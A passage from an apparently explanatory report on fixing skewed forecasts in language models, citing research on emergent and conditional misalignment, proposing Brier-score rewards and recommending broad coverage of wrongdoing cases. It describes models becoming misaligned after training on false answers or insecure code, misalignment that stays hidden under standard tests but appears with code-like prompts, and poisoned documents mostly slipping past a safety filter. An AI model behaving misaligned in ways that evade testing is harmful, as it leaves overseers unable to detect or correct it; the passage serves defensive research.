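The accuracy of the corrective examples matters too. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on wrong answers about harmless subjects such as arithmetic and cooking. The more strongly the model disbelieved the answers, the more misaligned it became. In mathematics, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 4% with slightly wrong training answers to over 60% with the most absurd ones, while training on correct answers had no such effect. This favours using real cases rather than invented ones to correct a skew. However, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that a true update can look false to a model if it contradicts what the model already believes. A model that believes nearly all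 embezzlers go to prison might become misaligned even when trained on accurate figures.

Mixing accounts of unpunished fraud with ordinary text may only conceal a problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. The model passed the standard tests, with less than 0.4% of its answers misaligned, but the rate was 22% when the researchers asked for answers in a format that resembled code. Even when the insecure code in the training data was openly requested for a class, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7% of the time to questions that came with a similar explanation. A developer who adds accounts of unpunished fraud should therefore test the model on questions about money and employers as well as on general ones.

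Screening the accounts would be difficult. In one of Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' experiments, a standard safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of the false documents. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that methods related to influence functions can find the most damaging examples, but that those examples differ from model to model. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that changing the format of the training data, but not its content, greatly reduced the effect. Researchers still disagree about why the effect occurs, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). Until they know, the safest version of this remedy is probably to use true, third-person reports that include the harm to the victims, and to add them during pretraining instead of presenting them as an assistant's answers.

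### Changing post-training

Changing the pretraining text would not remove a skew that arises later in training. The preference for inaction that Cheung and colleagues found seems to be one of these. According to Dolan, it was strong in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 but absent from the base model and from a version trained on data from psychology experiments. Maier blames the common practice of rewarding answers that people rate highly.

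For forecasts, a developer could reward accuracy instead. One standard measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting a conviction as 1 and no conviction as 0. Lower scores are better. If 39% of known embezzlers are convicted, a model that always says 61% has an average score of

0.39 × (1 − 0.61)² + 0.61 × (0 − 0.61)² ≈ 0.286

A model that always forecasts 39% scores 0.238, so training on this measure would push the forecast towards the real rate, even if the higher figure might sound comforting or stern to the people rating the answers.

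Training on one kind of forecast might not improve others. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on situations very similar to their tests could suppress bad behaviour in those tests without reducing it elsewhere. Training on conversations in which a user with an ethical dilemma received careful advice produced the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much text. By analogy, training only on embezzlement cases might leave the forecast for the burglary victim as skewed as before, so the training should cover many kinds of wrongdoing.

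The set of questions should also cover people who did right, such as employees who reported a fraud, or the model might learn to lower its probability estimates for all bad outcomes. The outcomes used for scoring should be chosen as carefully as the questions. If they came only from court records, the model would learn how often prosecuted embezzlers are convicted, and its scores would improve while its answers about embezzlers in general became less accurate.
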